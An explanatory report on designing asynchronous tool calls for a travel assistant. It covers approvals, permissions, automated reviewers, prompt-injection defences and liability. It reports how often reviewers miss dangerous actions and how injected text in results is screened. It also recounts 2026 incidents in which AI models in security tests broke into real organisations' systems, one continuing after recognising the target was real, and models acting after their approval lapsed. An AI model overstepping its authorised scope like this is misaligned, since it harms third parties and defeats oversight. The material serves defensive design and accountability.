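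Hooper and colleagues don't report how many calls the system wasted. Their accuracy scores depend on the final answer or state, so a discarded search doesn't lower them. A developer can measure the waste from logs. If 30 per cent of speculative searches turn out to be wrong, the application makes about 1.4 searches for each useful one. At 2 cents per search, each useful search costs nearly 3 cents. That may be a fair price for saving a second in a conversation, but not in a report generated overnight.

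Other systems also guess. Hooper and colleagues describe StreamRAG, which starts searches partway through a spoken question, and SHANKS, which processes speech in fixed pieces and can call tools between them. They note that such systems may start wrong calls and have no way to correct them. Atomix can try several plans at once, then keep the chosen plan's actions and undo or discard the rest. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, the abandoned plans left no lasting changes as long as irreversible actions were held back.

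Speculation suits actions that the application can abandon with little harm. A free hold on a hotel room may qualify if it expires by itself, but a booking with a cancellation fee doesn't, even though the application can reverse it. A speculative action can also affect other people before it is reversed, for example if a hold takes the last room and the hotel turns away a customer.

Even a tool that only reads can have consequences when it starts early, though Hooper and colleagues treat all such tools as safe. If the traveller says, "Look for a clinic near the hotel, actually, never mind," the search company may already have the query, and discarding the result doesn't take it back. A paid search costs money even if nobody uses the result, and a series of wrong guesses can exhaust a service's rate limit just before the search the traveller wants. Some apparent reads also change something,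 such as opening a link that works only once. A tool should start on a guess only if it changes nothing lasting, costs little, uses little of the rate limit, and sends no data the traveller would regret sharing if they changed their mind.

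## Authorising actions and checking what comes back

The assistant can hear the traveller's whole request clearly and still be about to make a booking the traveller has not agreed to. The software that runs a tool, usually the application, therefore has to check that someone has authorised the job before it starts. It also has to check the result before the model reads it. While the model waits during both checks with a synchronous tool, it keeps planning with an asynchronous tool as other results come in, and hours can pass between an approval and the action.

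### Sorting tools by the harm they can do

People don't want to approve every weather lookup, so the developer has to decide which tools run freely, which need approval and which the model never gets. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts calls by whether anyone can undo them and how far their effects reach. It weights each group, so one unneeded ticket purchase counts as much as 27 unneeded lookups. The table adds examples and rules for the travel assistant.

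| Effect of the call | Weight | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, limited to the user's own data | 1 | Draft an itinerary | Runs freely |
| Reversible, affects someone else | 3 | Hold a hotel room for an hour | Runs freely, one hold at a time |
| Irreversible, limited to the user's own data | 9 | Permanently delete a saved itinerary | Needs approval |
| Irreversible, affects someone else or spends money | 27 | Buy a non-refundable ticket, email a friend | Needs approval of the exact details |

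Cost can justify requiring approval even for reversible actions. A refundable hotel booking may tie up 354 euros on the traveller's card for weeks, so it should need approval. Searches at 2 cents each don't need approval, but a cap on their number stops a model from running thousands by mistake.

The model shouldn't get tools that no trip requires, such as one that changes the account password. An outside server may list such tools alongside useful ones. Spring lets developers filter tools by server, name or description before they reach the model.

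The rules should cover a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. In one of Sharma and colleagues' test tasks, an assistant has to raise a rent payment, but the landlord's notice contains hidden instructions to redirect a different payment. Both changes use the same tool. When the rules allowed any call to a tool the task needed, 36 per cent of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, remained possible. Restricting the arguments as well cut this to 0.2 per cent, but the permitted arguments came from the benchmark's own answers. The developer of a travel assistant can restrict some arguments with fixed limits, such as the traveller's budget and dates.

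### One booking, from call to payment

Suppose the traveller has chosen a non-refundable flight for 94 euros, and the model calls the booking tool. The application could handle the call like this:

1. It copies the details into a fixed record. It takes the passenger's name from the traveller's profile, so the model can't change it.
2. It checks the record against the limits and returns an error if, for example, the fare exceeds the budget. There is no point in asking the traveller to approve a booking that the rules forbid.
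3. It shows the traveller the flight, passenger, price and cancellation terms from the record.
4. If the traveller agrees, it saves an approval that covers this booking only and expires in ten minutes.
5. Just before the booking goes out, it checks that the approval is still valid and that the fare hasn't risen. It then marks the approval as used and gives the worker a credential for this one payment.

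The saved approval might look like this:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "ap_31",
  "action": "book_flight",
  "flight": "MAN-LIS, 2026-11-12, 07:10",
  "passenger": "profile_81",
  "max_total_eur": 94,
  "refundable": false,
  "idempotency_key": "trip_81_flight",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-20T10:10:00Z",
  "status": "unused"
}
```

A prompt instruction such as "never book without approval" is still useful because it prevents pointless calls. But the booking worker has to reject any call without a matching approval, even if the model has inferred that the traveller agreed.

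The software should build the approval screen from the record, because a model's description can leave something out. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this with European rules for remote payments, which tie the payer's code to the amount and the payee. In one of the paper's tests, a compromised agent added a hidden recipient to an email and didn't mention it. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the agent's description, but they all refused when the software displayed the real recipients.

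In this test, the models caught 30 per cent of all the attacks when working from the agent's descriptions and 98 per cent when working from the software's. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. Kodathala and colleagues did not test people, so the size of the benefit for a human approver is unknown.

The application can also send something different from what the traveller approved. Of the eight agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this, four allowed an action to change after approval. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a design that prevents this, the Verifiable Action Card, which checks details such as the recipient and amount again when the action is sent.

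*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats an approval as a right to act once, which lapses if the target, the value or the relevant state changes. If the application retries the action, the approval has already been used. For a flight booking, the application should let retries with the same idempotency key share one approval, since the airline will act on only one of them.

Each job should also get the narrowest credentials that let it finish. The search worker needs a key that doesn't permit purchases, and the booking worker needs a payment token that works once, for this airline, up to 94 euros. Software can try to choose permissions for each task automatically, but *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reports that one classifier removed at least one necessary permission from 21 per cent of tasks, and another did so in 11 per cent. An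 assistant with a dozen fixed tools is better off with permissions that a developer writes by hand.

### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the traveller approves the flight at 10:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:05, while the booking is still in a queue. The flight and the fare haven't changed, so a check of the price or version number would pass. The application has to check that the approval is still valid.

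Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action that ran. In the other 5, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as a script rewritten after approval. A better reviewer wouldn't solve this, because a correct decision can become wrong before anyone acts on it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) tested the expiry of approvals separately by assuming that every approval was correct when given.

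A program that runs its checks separately can also pass them using different approvals. Suppose the traveller approves a refundable ticket, and the airline then makes the fare non-refundable. The traveller approves the new terms but then withdraws that approval. The program checks whether any approval is still valid and finds the first one, then checks whether anyone approved the current terms and finds the second. It buys a non-refundable ticket that no valid approval covers. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring a single approval to pass every check at the moment the action takes effect.

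Santos-Grueiro also tested how five models behaved when the prompt stated the authorisation rule but an approval or a related fact changed partway through the task. When notified of the change in time, versions of GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. When not notified, all five usually went ahead with the action, even if they had a tool that would have revealed the change. An application should therefore tell the model at once when an approval is withdrawn, as well as blocking the action.

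If the approvals and the bookings are in the same database, the application can check the approval and save the booking in one step. An airline's system is separate, so there is a short gap in which the user can withdraw approval while the request is on its way. Santos-Grueiro closes such gaps with a temporary permit that the receiving service uses up as it makes the change. Few airlines are likely to offer this to a small developer, so the developer will have to treat a withdrawal during the gap as a cancellation.

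### While the traveller is deciding

When the model asks the traveller a question asynchronously, it keeps working and can act before the answer arrives. OpenAI tells developers to instruct the model to wait before any step that needs the answer, but a model can disregard an instruction. It could ask "Shall I book this flight?" and call the booking tool in the same response. The application therefore has to hold the booking until the traveller has approved it.

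While a flight booking waits for approval, the model may plan as if it had been approved. It could request a non-refundable hotel for the same dates, or email a friend that the flights are settled. Holding the flight booking doesn't prevent either action. The application can put the hotel and the flight in one transaction and keep the email in the queue until the airline confirms. The model also needs an accurate status such as "waiting for approval, not booked", especially if the interface requires a placeholder result.

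Approval requests can also pile up. A synchronous agent usually stops at its first request, but an asynchronous one may have a flight, a hotel and an airport transfer awaiting approval by the time the traveller checks their phone. Approving the transfer is useless if the traveller then rejects the flight, so the application should show related requests together, in the order they depend on one another, and remove any that no longer apply.

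Kodathala and colleagues also recommend merging duplicate requests, capping the number waiting and locking out an agent after repeated refusals. None of the seven frameworks they could test limited the number of requests within a run. Such limits help only partly, since flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time against the team's own design, which includes them.

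### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93 per cent. These rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent if 1 request in 200 were dangerous.

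An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database is at risk. They knew they were taking part in a study, though not what it measured. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it was about to make automated review the default. Even so, the low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because they were the same from start to finish.

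Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, and the flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which mode and what they were working on.

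People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of the plans are surely rejected over taste rather than safety. Still, a travel assistant should probably ask the user to approve a complete trip with a final price instead of interrupting five times. The application can then create a separate approval for each booking in the plan.

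### How often software catches one

Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. A quick first pass tends to block, and a slower pass checks again whatever the first one flagged. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

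OpenAI's equivalent in its coding agent, Codex, reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it changes the reviewer but not the sandbox's limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases, leaving 3 interruptions for the user.

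How many dangerous actions get past such reviewers depends on the test:

| Test | Dangerous cases that got through | Harmless cases blocked | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real mistakes by its agent | 17% | 0.4% | Only 52 dangerous actions |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported | The commands were obviously dangerous |
| Trębacz and colleagues, actions beyond the user's request | 9.7% | Not reported | Synthetic cases |
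| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ambiguous requests to auto mode | 81% | 31.9% of reviewed actions | Deliberately difficult cases |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, harm hidden in a project's own tools | 62.7% | 3.9% | Auto mode ran with other companies' models |

The two highest figures come from tests in which the command alone didn't show whether the action was acceptable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, and it missed 70 per cent of those that did reach it. Anthropic found a similar weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said authorised the action.

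Wu and colleagues tested a harmless-looking command that ran a tool that deleted or overwrote files. Their remedy, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports what changed, and undoes the changes if a reviewer rejects them. With Caper, 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1 per cent of the harmless versions. Without the report, the same reviewer blocked 61.8 per cent of them. They didn't test attackers who knew about Caper and could, for example, delay the damage.

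Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so nobody can try out a flight purchase this way. The nearest equivalent is a price quote from the airline just before payment.

Automated reviewers also need protection from the material they review. Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't read tool results either, because they may contain hostile text. The settings that control approval need protection too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings files can't switch auto mode on.

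When an agent asks the traveller a question asynchronously, OpenAI's interface returns the answer as a tool result. A reviewer like Anthropic's, which doesn't read tool results, would therefore miss the traveller's consent. A reviewer that did read them might mistake a sentence on a hotel's web page for consent. Keeping approvals in the application's own records avoids both problems.

For the travel assistant, an automated reviewer can reject bad bookings before the traveller has to look at them. It shouldn't approve a non-refundable purchase on the traveller's behalf, since it can only guess at their consent from earlier messages. In OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer similarly approves high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorisation.

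### Instructions hidden in results

A tool that only reads public pages can still return a prompt injection, such as an instruction to AI assistants on a hotel's page. Results therefore need to be checked before the model reads them, even when the job was harmless.

Anthropic scans tool results for signs of injection. If it finds any, it passes the result to the model with a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to the user's request. An injection then has to get past the scan, change what the model does and produce a call that the classifier accepts. The research system CaMeL is stricter: it tracks where each value came from and limits what untrusted data can influence, so text from a hotel's page couldn't determine who receives a payment.

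Sharma and colleagues tested CaMeL and four other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use and injection attacks. They asked each defence about calls that the task didn't need, whether or not a model had tried to make them. The score is the share of these calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm:

$$\text{open privilege} = \frac{\sum_{\text{unneeded calls allowed}} w}{\sum_{\text{all unneeded calls}} w}$$

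With one unneeded call from each row of the earlier table, the total weight is 40. A defence that allows only the ticket purchase scores 27/40, or 68 per cent. One that blocks the purchase and allows the other three scores 13/40, or 33 per cent.

| Defence | Open privilege | Attacks it would allow | Change in normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
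| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 0 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |

Progent and AC4A leave almost the same amount of privilege open, but one didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, while the other reduced it by more than a third of the total. Progent writes a list of permitted calls for each task and narrows it as results arrive, which suits an agent whose task becomes clearer as it works. Auto mode has the highest score here, but it is part of a coding tool and wasn't designed for the benchmark's banking tasks. An attack can also fail because the model ignores the injected text, even if the defence would have allowed it.

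Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test complete agents against 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced all 720 attempts, and none succeeded, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Auto-review. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result. Repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one, so an agent that resists every attack in 72 scenarios could still fail on up to about 4 per cent of similar ones. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

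OpenAI reports a higher figure from its own test, in which its reviewer rejected 99.3 per cent of actions caused by synthetic injections. The rate fell to 90.2 per cent when Trębacz and colleagues included deletion and data tampering, though they considered many of the missed cases too minor to block. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

### Placing and authenticating a late result

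A late result is harder for the model to interpret than a synchronous one, which comes directly after its call. Suppose the group fare for 12 people arrives three hours after the request, and by then the traveller has moved the trip by a week. If the airline's message is "dates confirmed as requested", the model has to work out which dates were confirmed and whether the traveller or the airline confirmed them.

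If an application pastes a late result into an ordinary user message, the text looks as though the traveller wrote it. Anthropic's format avoids this by putting tool results in their own type of block, with the ID of the call, although the message containing them still has the role "user". Feng and colleagues' AsyncFC delivers its pending values in user messages, so a developer who uses it should mark those values clearly as tool data. An automated reviewer that trusts user messages should also exclude these values.

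The application can label the group fare like this:

```json
{
  "source": "airline group desk",
  "request": "12 people, Manchester to Lisbon, 2026-11-12",
  "received_at": "2026-10-20T13:04:00Z",
  "request_still_current": false,
  "total_eur": 1068,
  "valid_until": "2026-10-21T13:00:00Z"
}
```

The application fills in the first four fields from its registry and clock, and only the last two come from the airline. The application should check that the price is a positive number in the expected currency and that the date is valid, then drop any field it didn't ask for. Restricting the fields is safer than relying on a label, which the model can ignore, because a field that accepts only a number can't hold an instruction. If the traveller needs the airline's free-text comments, the application can show them on screen without giving them to the model.

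Gim and colleagues reserve AsyncLM's interrupt marker for the software, so the model can't write one. Outside text needs the same restriction, so if a result contains the marker, the software should encode the marker as plain text before adding the result to the context.

If the fare arrives through a webhook, the application also has to establish who sent it, because anyone who finds the address can post a message there. A common method uses a secret key that only the sender and the receiver know. The airline computes a code from the key, the time and the exact content of the message, and sends it along:

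$$\text{code} = \mathrm{HMAC}(\text{key},\ \text{time} \,\|\, \text{message})$$

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The application handles the message in these steps:

1. It computes the code from the original bytes, before parsing them, and rejects the message if the codes differ.
2. It rejects a message whose time is more than a few minutes old, so that nobody can resend a genuine one later.
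3. It looks up the airline's reference in the registry. If no job is waiting for it, the message goes to a log and never reaches the model.
4. It checks the fields and delivers the result on the original call ID.

Alternatively, the application can treat the webhook as a signal that something has changed and fetch the fare from the airline's server. This takes an extra request, but a forged message can then cause only an unnecessary lookup. Either way, authentication shows only where a message came from, so a genuine message from the airline could still contain harmful text that someone else typed into a comment field.

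### Do better models need fewer checks?

Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day have the same permissions as employees, and training has already reduced some of the risk. In the Trajectory Labs test, an average of 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode switched off, compared with 19 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol without its reviewer. If a model almost never follows injected instructions, screening results is mostly wasted work, and every false alarm delays the user.

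But a rate of 0.09 per cent isn't low enough for an assistant that reads many hostile pages. If each attack succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 59 per cent. The risk is tiny for one traveller planning one trip, but a company that serves a million travellers has to plan for it. The incidents of 2026, which the next section covers, involved some of the strongest models available.

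Training also can't supply information that the model doesn't have. In some of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approval disappeared after the model's last decision but before the software acted, so even the best model would have made the same calls. A check in the software refused 28 such writes that the ordinary version carried out.

A capable model is still useful when a check refuses an action. In another test, coding agents tried to publish to a live system after someone had withdrawn their approval without telling them. The software blocked all 12 attempts, and in 11 cases the agent instead published to a test system it was allowed to use. A weaker model might have kept trying the blocked action.

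Actions that nobody can undo therefore need checks that hold whatever the model does. Santos-Grueiro's check added less than a millisecond on average, so speed is no reason to leave it out. Rules that are too strict do more harm, as the tasks lost under AC4A show, but a developer can limit that harm by writing strict rules for only a few tools. As models improve, the travel assistant could stop asking before it makes refundable bookings under 100 euros, but the worker that buys non-refundable tickets should still check for an approval.

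## Who answers when a delegated action does harm

An assistant whose booking worker checks for an approval can still buy the wrong thing. Suppose the traveller approves a non-refundable room in Lisbon from 12 November. A late result from an older search then leads the model to request the same room from 19 November, and the application books it for 354 euros. The booking is a delegated action, meaning a side effect that an agent produces with authority someone gave it. Four questions follow:

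1. Who caused the action technically? The application did, because it ran the booking tool.
2. Who could have prevented it? The application could have compared the dates with the approval. The provider could have trained a model that copes better with late results.
3. Who is liable in law? Probably the travel company, which may or may not be able to recover the money from someone else.
4. Who must report and repair it? The travel company should tell the traveller and ask the hotel for a refund at once, before anyone settles who pays.

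Knowing who ran the tool answers only the first question. In several incidents in 2026, all much more serious than a wrong hotel date, the answers to the other three differed.

### Anthropic's models in a partner's test environment

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic found the breaches in 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, the earliest from April.

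The tools ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic supplied the models without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released ones. It also supplied a prompt stating that the models had no internet access, but they did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup. The prompt set no limits on where a model could look. Either company could have prevented the breaches by checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have been enough to prevent them.

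Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation fits the open connection, but it doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising in its written reasoning that the target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in by then.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although three days later it was still trying to reach one of the organisations. The two it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits the company to repairs, but it isn't an admission of legal liability.

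### Four developers and one testing partner

ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also operated the environments in similar incidents involving Meta and OpenAI. Google later confirmed a case of its own.

In OpenAI's case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model breached the real one. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular informed it on 29 July and that the affected parties had been notified by the time it published its statement on 4 August. OpenAI attributed the internet access to a misconfigured test environment. It also promised to review how it handles outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, reduced safeguards and when to stop a test.

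Meta likewise blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Shepparton News. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Blunt Rochester questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how the company decides to authorise weaker guardrails during a test (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

Google's model accessed three real companies in May. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes a Google vice president saying the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware". Google also said the model stopped in each case once it identified the companies as real. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported in September that Google learned of the incidents at the end of July but judged that they didn't require public disclosure.

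Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available, attributes the clash of names to a human oversight, and says that the affected parties have been told. It traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three, only one of which involved a clash of names. The Record quotes a critic who complained that outsiders can't verify anything in the post, which gives no dates or named owners for the fixes.

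Irregular says its instructions gave the internal addresses where the models should find their target. Giving a model an address doesn't forbid it to go elsewhere. A developer who gives an agent a hotel's web address, for example, should block other addresses in software rather than assume the agent will stay there.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI seems to have run both the model and its tools, since no testing partner appears in the published accounts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. An internal OpenAI agent, without public models' usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the government that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.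 In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The agency saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The government took until 19 September, nine days after the email, to inform the prime minister's office.

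At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first but now thinks it better to notify people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI had accepted blame for the delay, but liability remained unsettled because the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

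| Case | When the breach happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except for one organisation |
| Google, with Irregular | May | End of July | Before Google's statement in September |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Not published | 29 July | By 4 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

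A late warning also delays the victim in carrying out its own duties. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a company generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. It can't start on that report while only people at an AI developer know about the breach.

### A company can't blame its software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that he could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

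The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also concerned wrong information, not an action. But its reasoning applies to a risk of asynchronous calling. If the travel assistant confirms a hotel booking while the call is still running, and the booking later fails, the company can hardly argue that the statement was the model's and not its own.

US law has long accepted contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, calls such software an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. A hotel could therefore hold a buyer to a booking made by software, even if nobody reviewed it first.

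When an agent makes a purchase, it can be hard to determine who the buyer is. The federal E-SIGN Act protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A traveller who approved a fare of 94 euros can reasonably dispute the purchase if the agent paid 140. The Act doesn't define the limits of an agent's authority, so a court would look to ordinary agency law and to evidence of what the traveller approved.

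Section 10 of the state act also lets an individual escape a contract after making a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report the mistake promptly and return anything received, without having benefited from it. An approval screen that lets the traveller correct the dates therefore protects the seller as well as the traveller. The rule covers a date the traveller mistyped, but not one the traveller's own agent got wrong.

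California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability or its share of the fault. In a lawsuit over a test like Irregular's, neither company could use the autonomy defence, but each could still argue that the other was at fault.

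### When the customer agrees and the website doesn't

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon while signed in to a customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that it had not authorised the agent's access. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the customer's permissions.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary order barring Perplexity's agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The judge found strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, so the question is unsettled, and developers should check the appeal's status before relying on either side's argument.

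If Amazon's view prevails, an assistant that signs in to an airline's website will need the airline's permission as well as the traveller's. Booking through an interface or MCP server that the airline offers for agents avoids the dispute, because the airline can set the conditions for access.

### European duties and compensation

Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A travel company with its own branded assistant can therefore be the provider of an AI system even though OpenAI or Google is the provider of the underlying model. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work, as a hotel chain would if it licensed the assistant for its reception desks.

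The act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring but not those used for ordinary travel booking. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, design for human oversight and report serious incidents. Deployers have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The travel company's main duty under the act is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

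Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 15 days, or two for the most severe cases, which Fortune (2026) wrongly attributes to Article 55. The code also sets a deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about another incident, in which agents took over a German wiki.

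Fortune also reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California requires large developers to report only a narrow group of critical incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Australia is considering a mandatory scheme, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

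The AI Act doesn't decide who compensates a victim, but the revised Product Liability Directive partly does, for products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a victim may be able to claim from both the company behind an assistant and the company behind its model. Neither company can avoid this liability by contract. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective.

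The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. It could apply if an agent wiped a traveller's holiday photos, but it wouldn't cover the 354 euros for the wrong hotel dates. For that money, the traveller would need a claim in contract or under consumer law. The traveller also lives in Manchester, and the directive doesn't bind the UK.

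### What provider terms leave to the customer

The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 divide responsibility similarly. The customer, here the travel company, is responsible for activity under its account and for judging whether the model's output suits its purpose. The providers promise to defend customers against certain copyright and other intellectual-property claims, but that is little help with a mistaken booking. For most other claims, both providers cap their liability at roughly the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Google's general terms for its developer interfaces have used six months of fees.

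Under these terms, a travel company that spends $3,000 a year on a model could recover at most about $3,000 from OpenAI or Anthropic, even if the model's errors cost it $50,000 in refunds. It would first have to show that the provider was liable. Large customers can negotiate other terms. The cap doesn't bind the traveller, who never signed the contract, but a traveller who sues the provider directly still needs a legal basis for the claim.

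The same terms apply when the provider runs the tool, as with a hosted search or a managed agent. The customer is still responsible for the account but has fewer chances to stop a call. Before handing over a tool that can cause losses, a developer should ask the provider for terms that specifically cover that tool's failures.

### Should whoever runs the tool be liable?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a client tool, that is often the application, because it can refuse the call. In the wrong-hotel case, the application could have compared the two dates with a few lines of code. The party running a tool can also stop it. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute noticed models going beyond the limits of one of its own tests in July, the institute contained the activity within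 about an hour. A rule based on who runs the tool would also help victims know whom to sue.

But that party can only stop what it notices. The institute's test started three days before its monitoring picked up the problem, and the breaches in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for up to three months. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. It also says ordinary monitoring is of little use because the tests consist of simulated attacks.

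The provider decides how a model behaves in situations its instructions don't cover, and it can see patterns across customers that no single customer can. If a model confuses old and new search results in 1 of every 10,000 bookings, a travel company that makes 500 bookings a year will see the error about once in 20 years. The provider could find it in a day and correct it for everyone. If only the travel company were liable, the provider would have little reason to look for such errors.

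If liability fell on whoever ran the tool, a developer could also avoid it by handing its riskiest tools to a small contractor with no money to compensate anyone. Under such a rule, the companies whose models broke into real systems during the tests with Irregular would have owed the victims nothing, though the tests weren't arranged to avoid liability.

A better rule for the travel assistant would make the company that sold the service compensate the traveller first, whoever ran the tool. The company could then recover from the provider if a reasonable check at the moment of the call wouldn't have caught the error. It would pay for the wrong hotel dates itself, because it could easily have compared them with the approval. If the model had described a non-refundable room as refundable, and the application had no field to check this against, the provider should pay part of the cost. The provider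 should also usually pay for failures in tools it runs. This would require changing the liability caps in provider terms, which would otherwise often limit recovery to a year's fees.

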